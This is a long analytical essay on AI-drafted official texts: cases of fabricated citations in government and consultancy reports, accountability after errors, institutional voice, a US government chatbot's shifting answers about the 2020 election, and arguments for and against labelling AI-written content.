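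The revised report discloses one use of AI, but apparently not the one that caused the errors. Deloitte's list of changes for the department included a new note in the methodology on the tool that had analysed the code, but did not mention the tools that had completed the citations. A reader who took the note as a guide to where mistakes might be would check the code analysis instead of the citations.

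### The White House health report

In May 2025 the Trump administration released its *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health. According to Bhattacharya, it cited studies that did not exist, credited real ones to the wrong authors or journals, and drew wrong conclusions from others. The Washington Post found "oaicite", a leftover that often indicates ChatGPT use, attached to some web addresses in the references. The administration's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours.

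This was by far the fastest correction of the three, and the least explained. Journalists could ask what had happened, but they could not withhold a payment or suspend anyone. "Formatting" does not explain how a study that nobody conducted got into a government report. A quick correction can even make it harder to hold an institution to account, because the faulty text disappears before anyone finds out how it came about.

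### How the errors came to light

In all three cases, readers found the faults by looking up references. The same happened at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources invented by AI. German researchers had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect.

The institutions could have done this check themselves. If six of 67 references are false, an official who looks up ten at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and looking up 20 raises the chance to 89%. Checking all 67 at five minutes each would take less than a working day. Ten random checks of ENISA's footnotes would have had a 42% chance of finding an error.

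An outsider can easily check whether a reference leads to a real work, but most other errors are much harder to spot. Deloitte also had to correct its AI-shortened account of the court case, and only someone who knew the case would have noticed the error. Known incidents of AI errors in official text therefore probably include too many false citations and too few false summaries. Errors in benefits letters are probably especially likely to go unnoticed, because these letters usually have no footnotes or expert readers.

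In South Africa, an AI label might have led someone to check the references on the first day instead of the fourteenth, but the Cabinet had already approved the draft by then. In Australia, the client department knew that Deloitte was using AI and still published the false citations, so a label such as "prepared with the help of AI" would have given it no new information. A label stating that a model completed the references would have shown exactly what to check, but a firm willing to disclose that would probably have checked them first. The White House case is the only one where even a vague label might have mattered afterwards, because it would have made "formatting" a less convincing explanation.

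### Courts and ordinary responsibility

A South African labour case shows that institutions can correct an AI error without any rule about AI. In August 2026 Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at the country's public body for settling workplace disputes, allowed six former Post Office employees to take unfair dismissal claims to arbitration. The Post Office was in business rescue, a legal protection for companies in financial trouble, and its administrators challenged his ruling in court. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* that the judge found Fakude had relied on a judgment that did not exist, apparently after using AI without checking its output. The court declared the ruling void because business rescue barred the proceedings, a reason that would have applied whoever had written the ruling.

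This worked because the commissioner had to give reasons, a court could examine them, and the losing side had lawyers and a lot at stake. A claimant seeking a small benefit may have the same right of appeal but never use it.

Another South African department, Home Affairs, went further than the courts would have required. After News24 found untraceable references in its work too, it appointed two law firms to run disciplinary proceedings and to review every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, according to Legalbrief. The review is so broad partly because the department had no records of AI use. If staff had logged when they used AI, the lawyers could have started with those documents.

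### US rules and whose reasons they contain

Federal agencies in the United States must give reasons for their rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments and explains its final decision. A court can strike the rule down as arbitrary if the explanation is inadequate. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department's road safety agency because it had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without considering a rule that required airbags alone. Courts generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later.

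At the comment stage of this process, the CDC already uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Transportation Department plans to use an agentic system (one that carries out a series of steps with little supervision) to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's notice of a Bloomberg report from August 2026. These uses prompted the former officials to warn that courts might overturn rules made with AI's help.

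Suppose a proposed rule on truck brakes draws 40,000 comments, nearly all of them copies of one letter, but one engineer points out that the required test gives false results in freezing weather. A sentiment tool would label the engineer's comment "opposed", along with thousands of others. Agencies have to answer significant objections, so if no official reads this one, the final rule will leave it unanswered and a trucking company can sue.

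In the Bloomberg report, Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, raised the broader difficulty that people generally can't understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions, while the law demands reasoned decisions. This objection is weaker than it seems, because judges can't observe how an official reaches a conclusion either. They examine the published reasons and the evidence the agency had before it. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it first. An agency could argue that a model does the work of such a subordinate, and the argument would be fairly good if officials read the comments that mattered.

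The same distinction applies if a model drafts the rule itself. If an official decides on a brake standard for three reasons and has a model put them into legal prose, they are still the official's reasons, just as a minister's speech states the minister's position whoever drafted it. But if the official chooses the standard first and then asks the model for a justification, the published reasons could be sound and still have played no part in the decision. A court would rarely discover this, since judges seldom question officials about their thinking without strong evidence of bad faith.

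The prompts would show whether officials gave the AI a list of reasons to write up or asked it to "justify a 30-metre limit". A notice on the rule stating that AI had helped would not show this, and opponents would mostly learn from it that there might be something to find.

### Blaming the tool and hiding the failure

Some people fear that an AI label gives an institution something to blame. If a flood warning is labelled "generated by AI", the agency can blame the software for a wrong river level, even though its own staff chose the software and decided not to check the figure.

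The incidents offer little sign of this so far. South Africa's director-general said "the irresponsible use of AI tools" had compromised the policy, as ITWeb reported, but that puts the blame on the users. Malatsi spoke of "a feeling of being misled" and of having relied on the drafters' integrity, according to EWN's *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*. The blame fell on two officials under him, and Jordan-Dyani had to deny that the department was looking for scapegoats. Other politicians blamed Malatsi himself, and the parliamentary group of the ANC, the largest party, condemned him in the ANC's *Statement on Minister Malatsi's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Deloitte's chief executive did not blame AI either.

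None of these texts had a label, though, so they can't show what an institution would do with one. All three institutions had a reason to keep quiet about the tool, since their undisclosed use of it was part of the scandal. An institution that had warned its readers in advance could more easily argue that they knew the risk. The NWS comes close to this with its notice that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of its translations.

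That suggests the danger comes more from the disclaimer than from disclosing the use of AI. "This text was generated by AI and may contain errors" passes some of the risk to the reader. "A model drafted this notice and the duty hydrologist checked the river levels" discloses just as much about AI, but makes it harder for the agency to escape blame because the agency has stated who checked what.

The opposite claim, that not disclosing AI use hides where a process failed, has much better support. Malatsi told the committee that nobody had flagged during drafting that AI was used or that some references could not be verified, so the people approving the draft had no warning. In Australia, an academic spotted the false sources before the client knew that a model had handled the citations, and even after that discovery Deloitte told the client it was a transcription problem.

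The damage came from drafters not telling the people who relied on them that they had used AI. A line in a covering note to the director-general would have been more useful than a label for the public. But even that depends on drafters being candid, and someone who does not check a reference may not disclose using a chatbot either. Deloitte had trained its staff and had a policy on telling clients, but the policy failed. Malatsi sensibly concluded that institutions should check what people submit rather than rely on them to disclose AI use. Looking up the references catches a false one whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

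### What helps a forum more than a label

An institution could make itself answerable for a text in several other ways. The Deloitte case is a useful test of them because the correspondence is public.

| Measure | What it gives a forum | Likely effect in the Deloitte case |
|---|---|---|
| General AI label | A reason to check the text | Little, because the department knew that Deloitte was using AI |
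| Named responsible official | Someone to question | A particular partner would have had to say who had checked the citations |
| Duty to correct | A public account of what was wrong and why | The revised report would have had to state that AI had produced false citations |
| Retained drafts and prompts | Evidence of where the error entered | The department could have compared the source list with what the tool returned |

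Naming an official on a text shows people whom to question first and gives that official a good reason to read it. The EU's idea of editorial responsibility is looser, since an organisation can hold it. However, the named official may be a junior employee whom the institution can blame to protect itself, which is roughly what South African members of parliament suspected. Naming a senior official works better, combined with records of what everyone else did.

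A duty to correct must specify what a correction includes, or institutions will satisfy it as the White House did. Rishniw's demands of Deloitte are a reasonable model. She asked for a statement that the department could publish beside the new version, setting out the corrections and how the firm had verified its references. Deloitte supplied a letter and copies with every change marked, but it sent the copies under the subject line "Not for distribution". The department quietly put the new version online on a Friday, and the public learned most of the other details through freedom of information requests.

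Retained drafts seem to have made the biggest difference to what anyone could find out. Deloitte could explain how the errors arose because it could describe what its staff had given the tools, including the source list and the draft citations. A month after withdrawing its policy, South Africa's department still couldn't say whether the false references had come from ChatGPT or the Chilean document. Apart from the police reports covered by California's law, few official texts come with a specific duty to keep what a model wrote. Keeping drafts is feasible, though. When asked about its AI strategy, New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) explained what staff had used Microsoft Copilot for and released its drafts from April and May 2025 in full.

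All of these measures, like most accountability, work after the event. They can get a claimant's money back, but they can't help a family that has already driven towards a flooded bridge because of a wrong street name. A label has the advantage of prompting readers to check the text before they act on it, if they have some way to do so.

Disclosure is also more effective when it goes to someone with power over the author. After Deloitte gave the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador a healthcare report with false citations, the province changed its tender documents. Bidders must now disclose "all intended uses" of AI. The province may assess the risks before or after it awards the contract, and unlike an ordinary reader who sees a label, it can refuse to sign.

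## Institutional voice: whether anyone is speaking

Readers may feel that nobody is talking to them even when an institution names the officer responsible for a text, keeps every draft and corrects mistakes promptly. Their complaint is about institutional voice, the institution's ability to state a position that is recognisably its own and that it stands behind.

Critics of AI drafting claim that nobody means the words, that all institutions will come to sound alike, and that institutions will stop working out what they think because they did that by writing drafts. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a ministry could mean every word of a text that sounds like any other ministry's.

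### Whether a group can mean what a model wrote

A ministry has no mind of its own with which to mean its words, even when people write all of them. In "Group Assertion" (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes two ways a group can say something. Its members can coordinate, as when twenty protesters each hold up one letter of a slogan. More often, a spokesperson speaks for the group. On her account, the group then asserts something if the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has the authority to convey it, and acts as the group's representative in doing so.

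A spokesperson can assert something on a group's behalf even if the group's members don't believe it. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey treats group belief separately from group assertion, which lets her explain how a company can lie by asserting that its product is safe when the people who run it believe otherwise.

These conditions do not mention who composed the sentence. If a hydrologist reads a model's draft of a flood notice, agrees with it and releases it, the agency has asserted its contents as fully as if the hydrologist had typed them. The conditions are harder to apply when whoever releases the text has not read it. An official who approves a 40-page report unread intends to publish it, but it is hard to claim that the official intends to convey an invented statistic on page 31. When a bulletin is fully automatic, nobody intends to convey that hour's river level. At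 most, the people who set up the system intend it to pass on whatever the gauges show.

In "Artificial Speech and Its Authors" (2013), the philosopher of technology Philip Nickel argued that programs that generate text can author original messages and imitate the force of a promise or a warning. This leaves open who, if anyone, is responsible for those messages. His answer is proxy speech, in which law or convention assigns responsibility to someone other than whatever produced the words.

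Courts and tribunals have begun to hold institutions responsible for what their chatbots say. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a ticket after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline denied liability, and a tribunal in British Columbia took its argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt.

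A text can therefore commit an institution even if nobody there meant it. The institution is still Goffman's principal in the sense of being responsible for the words, though perhaps not in the sense of holding the beliefs they express. Responsibility was enough for Air Canada to owe a refund, whatever its staff had intended. It is much less clear whether responsibility is enough for a message of sympathy.

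### The ghostwriter reply

Defenders of AI drafting often point out that leaders rarely write their own words anyway. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Leaders have long signed words that other people wrote.
2. Audiences accept those words as the leader's own.
3. The words are the leader's own because the leader approved them.
4. A leader can approve a model's draft in the same way.

AI drafting would then change nothing about whose words they are.

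Step 1 is true. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both drafted parts of George Washington's Farewell Address, which Washington then revised. Step 2 is stronger than it first seems, because audiences evidently accept words written by someone else, even in mourning. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Ronald Reagan gave the nation a speech written by Peggy Noonan, and people still remember it as his.

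Step 3 leaves out the ghostwriter. Noonan wrote about deaths that had shocked her too, for a president whose way of speaking she knew. A leader who approves such a speech after one quick reading still passes on something a person meant. When a model writes the draft, all the meaning has to come from the leader's approval, so a careless approval does more damage.

Step 4 therefore depends on how people approve AI drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's own text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

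The writers changed the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, usually slightly. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. This supports the ghostwriter reply, because people do adopt a model's words as their own. But readers who did not know about the AI rated the same writers' views as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and most writers had said they would not want that. The researchers then showed pop-up warnings about such effects to some of another 669 writers, and those who saw the warnings edited no more often than the rest.

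These writers had little at stake, and a minister's office would probably read more carefully. The result still matters for official text because the writers were approving drafts that stated their own opinions. An official who approves a draft on a minister's behalf has a harder job, since a shift in emphasis is easier to miss when the opinion is someone else's.

### A statistical release, an apology and a condolence letter

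When a statistics office announces the unemployment rate, readers want the figure to be right and the office to defend it. Few care who wrote the sentence, so the comparison with ghostwriting works well here. But the wording can still change the claim. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics typically writes that a rate "changed little" when the movement is too small to distinguish from sampling error. If a model replaced that with "rose", the bureau would be announcing an increase that its statisticians had not found.

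An apology has to name what the institution did wrong, accept the blame and explain what will change. In February 2008 Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, apologised in Parliament to the Indigenous people whom governments had taken from their families as children. In the speech he told the story of one of them, Nanna Nungala Fejo, whom he had visited days earlier. An AI model could have turned notes of that visit into good prose, but Rudd would still have had to visit her and listen.

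Using AI to draft an apology does little harm if the leaders have already found out what happened and decided what they will promise, but it does harm when it lets them skip that work. A model asked only for a sincere apology to affected customers may well include a promise of a full internal review that nobody has ordered.

A condolence letter contains almost no information and matters mainly for the effort behind it. On 13 February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later an office at Vanderbilt University's college of education, Peabody College, emailed students a message about the shooting that emphasized inclusion and respect. A line at the end cited ChatGPT as the source of a paraphrase. The student newspaper, the Vanderbilt Hustler, pointed out that the message referred to "recent Michigan shootings" although there had been only one incident.

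Nicole Joseph, an associate dean, apologised the next day and called the use of ChatGPT "poor judgment". The college's dean, Camilla Benbow, said the email had not gone through the usual layers of review, and two officials stepped back from their duties in the office while the college investigated.

The message meets Lackey's conditions. The staff had authority to write to students, acted for the college and, as Joseph's apology showed, believed in what the email conveyed about inclusion. It still failed as a condolence, because a condolence is mainly meant to express a feeling rather than to assert something. Philosophers of language class condolences with thanks and congratulations, as speech acts that are insincere without the feeling they express. The staff may well have been upset by the shooting, but the email gave students no sign of it, and the note about ChatGPT made it seem that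 writing three sentences of their own had been too much effort.

Vanderbilt had also disclosed that it used a model. An equally bland message written by a person would probably have bored the students and gone unreported. So the ghostwriter reply holds for a condolence letter only if a person wrote it. A dean's clumsy paragraph would have served the students better than a polished one from a model, whether or not the model's use was disclosed.

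### Whether institutions come to sound alike

In experiments, AI help can make different people's writing more alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had 38 people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a version trained further on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained model were more similar to one another, but the basic model didn't have this effect. The similarity came from the model's sentences, since the people's own sentences stayed as varied as before.

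Another experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, gave AI autocomplete suggestions to some of 118 participants from India and the United States. The Indian participants' writing moved towards American style. An Indian public body's writing could shift the same way if it drafts with the same products, without anyone choosing the change.

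Röttger and colleagues had more than 10,000 people rate the writers' own paragraphs and the AI-assisted ones on 29 measures, such as how confident and well educated the writer seemed. On 22 of them, ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs were significantly closer together. Much of this came from AI raising the ratings of writers who had seemed weakest. Writers who had seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. Overall, the spread in apparent confidence shrank by about 15%.

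A small council without a press officer would welcome AI help that made its notices read as well as a ministry's. But AI also narrowed writers' emotional range, making them sound more hopeful and less angry. Some anger might be useful in a regulator's notice about a faulty heater that has killed people.

Institutions also have a reason to accept the sameness. In a game with real money, readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more out of 20 than unassisted ones, without knowing that AI was involved. The advantage was 2.49 pence where AI had changed impressions of the writer a lot and 0.58 pence where it had changed them little. The researchers cut one distortion, in how extreme writers seemed, by 55%. They generated several drafts and picked the one that a second model predicted would best match the writer's stance. With this method, 48.8% of writers preferred the AI version to their own,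 compared with 58.9% without it. A simple instruction to preserve the writer's stance had no significant effect.

Official prose was formulaic long before AI. In 1946 George Orwell complained that political writers assembled their prose from ready-made phrases. In "Bankspeak" (2015), Franco Moretti and Dominique Pestre found that the World Bank's annual reports had become steadily more abstract since 1946, filling with nouns such as "governance" and long strings of items joined by "and". One could therefore argue that a model only imitates what it learned from human writers.

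The reply is partly right, but it overstates how alike ministers' and chatbots' prose are. The UK classifier that Suvanto and colleagues built, which uses only words and pairs of words, distinguished pre-2021 ministerial statements from model-written versions with 95% accuracy, judging one paragraph at a time. The Swedish one reached 97%. Neither could have done that if ministers already wrote like chatbots. One of the human examples, on a whaling conference, mentions that the meeting marked 70 years of the whaling convention and 30 of the ban on commercial whaling. One of the model's examples contains a promise to work with partners to uphold "our values and interests". Human officials write that sentence too, and the models were working from summaries that had already lost some detail, but the whaling example gives the reader facts specific to its subject.

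Clarity is a better defence of AI drafting than tradition is. Readers in China rated official replies as more polite and slightly clearer when a model had rewritten them. A letter explaining how to renew a permit does not need a distinctive voice, and a plain style shared by every office would improve it.

Sameness in writing does more harm where readers need to tell speakers apart. Citizens comparing proposals from two parties in a parliament, for example, need to see where they differ. People have also relied on familiar style as a rough way to spot a forged letter from the tax office, but now that anyone can produce flawless official prose, they need another way to check.

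### Whether institutions stop working out what they think

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make the broadest version of this argument in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025). Their subject is civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the press. In their view these work because people with expertise hold defined roles, challenge one another and gradually adapt the rules while keeping the public's respect. They argue that AI undermines this in three ways:

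- It erodes expertise, because people hand over the tasks through which they would have learned.
- It short-circuits decisions, because an answer arrives without anyone having had to weigh and defend it.
- It isolates people, who consult a system when they would once have consulted a colleague.

They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

Suppose a transport ministry has to explain why it will close a railway line. The official drafting the explanation plans to cite falling passenger numbers, but finds that they rose. The policy team then admits that the real reason is the cost of repairing a bridge. The minister now has to decide whether to defend that reason in public, and may keep the line open instead. If a model writes the explanation, it can supply three plausible reasons straight away, and nobody discovers that the ministry had not agreed on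 one.

There is little evidence that this happens. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, against 11% in each of the other groups. Someone who can't quote a text probably didn't work out much by writing it. But the participants wrote short essays on set topics and had no need to defend them later, whereas an official may have to defend a text before a committee.

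A model can also help a group find its position. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), gave a language model the individual opinions of British people in small groups on divisive questions. The model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

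This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI drafting must stop institutions from thinking. The members had to form an opinion first and then object to the draft, and they did their thinking in those objections. Official clearance also lets each office object, provided its staff read the draft as something they might disagree with. The danger is therefore greatest when a model writes the draft before anyone has taken a position and nobody argues with the result. Hartzog and Silbey's "death sentence" for institutions is a much stronger claim than that.

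In August 2025, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson said he regularly asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot LeChat for a "second opinion", including what others had done and whether Sweden should do the opposite. Euronews (2025) reported that his press secretary described the tools as a sounding board. Kristersson drew criticism for this, but a leader who asks a chatbot for the case against a policy is at least still the one making the decision.

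Olle Thorell, a Social Democratic member of parliament, used ChatGPT in 2024 to write 180 written questions to ministers. Critics objected to the burden on ministers' staff. A parliamentary question works because a member wants to know something and can oblige a minister to answer. If nobody had wondered about the matter before the model suggested it, officials would be spending hours on a question that did not come from a member's own curiosity.

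Motions, the formal proposals that Swedish members submit to parliament, lie between these cases. The classifier flagged AI paragraphs in nearly a tenth of those from 2025–26, with no significant difference between parties, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Members of rival parties may therefore be using similar models to argue opposite sides, though the study did not measure whether their motions have become more alike. Some of these members may have told the model which points to argue, while others may have given it only a topic, such as rural healthcare.

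Jan Riise, the Green Party's spokesperson on AI, told Euronews in *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) that he prefers to rely on his own words and has never asked AI for a whole proposal. He thinks politicians should label their use of AI. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of parliaments, recommends labels that give the tool and its version, as Suvanto and colleagues note. A voter would learn about the wording from such a label, but not whether the member had a view before opening the chatbot. The surest way to find out is to ask the member to defend the motion in debate.

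### What the US government said about the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers the public's questions about the federal government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and is meant to draw its answers from official sources. Within hours it was contradicting the president's claim that he won the 2020 election. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026), *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) and *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported its answers over two days.

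| When | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at launch | Fraud in the 2020 election | Federal sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | The 2020 election | A refusal to answer "political questions" |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Who won in 2020 | A refusal to give political commentary, "including election results" |
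| 30 September, to a user in Arkansas | Who won in 2020 | Biden, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| 30 September | Whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | No, according to the official price index |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Who won in 2020 | Biden |

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted one of the chatbot's early answers, calling it a straight answer from "someone in the Trump administration". The joke was that no person had given it. No spokesperson intended to convey that Biden had won, and the president who launched the site has insisted for years that he did not. Under Lackey's conditions, the chatbot's answer was not an assertion by the White House.

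But on these questions the chatbot was repeating what other parts of the government had already said. The National Archives published the 306–232 count, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the price index. Officials with the authority to release those figures did so deliberately, and a citizen who quoted the chatbot could point to the record behind its answer.

The chatbot told Weissert that the Pentagon is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which is the department's legal name. A 2025 order from Trump allows "Department of War" as a secondary title. A human spokesperson would know that the two names were in dispute and would have instructions on which to use. The chatbot's answer favored one side, though apparently no one had decided that it should.

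The refusals are the hardest to interpret because no published record explains them. An electoral vote count is official information, so a policy of answering from official sources does not account for the site withholding it. If staff changed the chatbot's instructions, they did so without announcing it, and the refusal was the closest thing in the episode to a deliberate government act.

It may also have been partly an accident. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that chance can determine whether a model treats a borderline question as too political. Gemini and Grok may handle such questions differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads a foundation for independent AI evaluation, agreed that chance was a possible explanation but said the site's restrictions might be steering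 answers towards the president's views. The agency that runs federal websites did not immediately answer questions about those restrictions.

A citizen therefore couldn't tell whether the site's silence was official or a technical accident. The White House could have settled this by confirming the answers, withdrawing them or explaining the refusals, but its statement promised only that the site would "continue to be updated" with accurate information. The White House had not taken a position on the election that it stood behind through America.gov, although thousands of people could reasonably have thought it had.

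The next version, due in early 2027, is meant to let people complete applications and renewals, such as enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. A wrong answer there could cost someone money that they may have no legal way to recover. A retired Navy welder lost six months of a disability pension by following a government employee's mistaken advice, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed the payment. If the same rule covers a chatbot, someone who trusts America.gov will have less protection than Air Canada's customer did.

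## Should institutions have to disclose: the arguments tested

The retired welder who followed bad official advice could not get his lost pension back. When the law offers so little help afterwards, people have good reason to want to know beforehand how far they can rely on what an institution sends them. That is one argument for requiring institutions to disclose AI authorship. Another is that an office will check its work if it has to disclose its use of AI.

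### Are readers entitled to know?

The argument from reliance has two premises:

1. People are entitled to facts that bear on how far they should rely on an official text.
2. AI authorship is such a fact.

If both are true, institutions should disclose AI authorship.

Taken literally, readers' entitlement to know what makes a text more likely to be wrong covers far too much. Errors in a letter are more likely if its drafter started last week or the lawyer checking it stopped at page ten, but nobody thinks the letter should mention either. A defender has to limit the entitlement to important facts that readers can't find out for themselves and could act on. That narrower version is hard to reject, at least where someone's money or safety depends on the text.

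The argument also doesn't establish that an institution must disclose AI authorship on the text itself, since people can request many official records. A claimant with a month to appeal can't wait for a records request, so any notice has to come with the letter. But an economist reading the unemployment figures can look up how the statistics office writes its releases. The conclusion therefore holds for some official texts but not others.

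How much AI authorship should affect a reader's trust in an official letter depends on what else the office did. Where checking works well, the most important fact is whether somebody checked the letter. In an invented example, 2% of letters written by staff contain a serious error, as do 2% of AI drafts that a competent colleague has checked and 10% of AI drafts that nobody has checked. If the office checks nine AI drafts in ten, 2.8% of its AI letters contain a serious error. Learning that AI wrote a letter would raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 2% to 2.8%, and learning that nobody had checked it would raise the estimate to 10%.

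The premise can be defended by pointing to the kind of errors models make rather than how often they make them. Models invent references and borrow rules from better-known schemes, so a claimant who knows that a model drafted the explanation of the rules has a reason to look up the rule. The Australian Government's guidance *Be clear about AI-generated content* assumes that people can use this information. It says that openness about AI helps people understand how much they can rely on content and builds trust.

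The experiments do not support that advice very well. Disclosure has often lowered trust, and it has not made readers better at judging what is true. In the Chinese study of science posts, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labelling AI images made people less inclined to believe the political posts beside them, even when the posts were true. Readers cannot tell from a bare "AI" label which part of the text to doubt.

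Some defenders of disclosure do not rely on accuracy. Henna Virkkunen invoked a "right to know" for Europeans, which applies even if they do nothing with the knowledge. Some people simply want to know whether a person wrote to them. That is a real interest, but institutions have never had to disclose human speechwriters, so its defenders need a reason to treat models differently. The best available reason is that a speechwriter can mean the words. This is persuasive for a letter of sympathy but much less so for a reminder to renew a parking permit.

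### Does a duty to disclose make institutions check?

The argument from checking has three premises:

1. An institution that has to disclose AI use will check its text more carefully.
2. More careful checking means that fewer errors reach the public.
3. No simpler rule would achieve as much.

Few people dispute that checking the substance of a text reduces errors. It is less clear that requiring disclosure leads to checking. An office that must label everything AI helped write uses the same label whether an expert spent an hour on the draft or nobody read it, so the requirement gives it no reason to check.

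Labelling text as AI-written might make the people who issue it less careful. In a 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised made high estimates. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those whose conflict stayed hidden, perhaps because the warning made exaggeration feel fairer. An official who prints "may contain errors" on a letter could also feel excused from checking for them, although officials, unlike the advisers, aren't paid to mislead.

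Exempting reviewed text from labelling gives an office a reason to check its drafts, but also a reason to claim falsely that it did. Suppose an office loses 3 units in staff time if it checks a draft properly and 4 in trust if it publishes the draft with a label. An honest office will check. If a false claim has a 5% chance of discovery and the office loses 20 when discovered, a less scrupulous office will publish without a label and claim that somebody checked the draft, because its expected loss is only 1. Doubling readers' dislike of labels would not change that choice, but raising the chance of discovery above 15% would, because the expected loss from a false claim would then be greater than the loss from checking.

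That is why the premise about simpler rules is doubtful. A government that wants its staff to check drafts can directly require them to do so and to record who did it. Supporters of labels can answer that outsiders never see an internal duty but can see a label and complain if one is missing. However, someone who sees no label cannot tell whether the text needed one, so complaints also depend on the records.

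### Honest institutions pay and silent ones do not

A ministry may lose trust by volunteering that it uses AI, whereas staying silent loses it trust only if somebody finds out. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a poll of 1,000 adults, 73.7% of whom wanted election campaigns always to disclose the use of AI to write messages. Yet 44.7% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign had used AI for materials such as websites and canvassers' scripts, and only 11% said they would be more likely.

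At least 18% of the respondents must have given both answers, because 73.7% and 44.7% add up to 118.4%. The two answers are consistent. Someone who disapproves of AI-written politics wants a label in order to act on it, and sees the disclosure penalty as the purpose of the rule.

Voluntary disclosure is unfair to institutions that disclose. If two ministries use the same chatbot and only one labels its reports, the one that labels them looks worse. This is a good reason to make disclosure mandatory, because neither ministry gains by staying quiet if both must label their reports.

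This reply assumes that both ministries comply, but few institutions now disclose much. The search of UK and Swedish parliamentary texts found no disclosure of AI use. Global Alliance's *Reimagining Tomorrow 2026* (2026), a survey report by a worldwide federation of public relations associations, calls disclosure the profession's "most immediate unmet obligation". If most offices ignored a duty to disclose, the honest ones would be in the same position as they are now.

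A duty to disclose would also have to settle the wording, because few ministries would choose to say that they used AI to save money. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on credits for AI content in social media, cites a study in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the stated reason was protecting someone's privacy than when it was saving money.

### Unlabelled text gains credit it has not earned

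If only some AI content has a label, people may assume that content without one is genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It resembles the implied truth effect, in which people believe unflagged headlines more readily once fact-checkers have flagged others.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labelling some images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts each, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two, a random three of the six AI images were labelled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Either label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing labels raised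 the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

The effect on each unlabelled image was small, but there were three times as many of them as labelled images. Across all 12 images, the labelled ones lost about 0.27 points in total and the unlabelled ones gained about 0.17. Most of the gain seems to have gone to the real photographs, where higher ratings were justified. Their ratings rose by 0.024 each. The unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011 each, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to establish a difference between the two increases.

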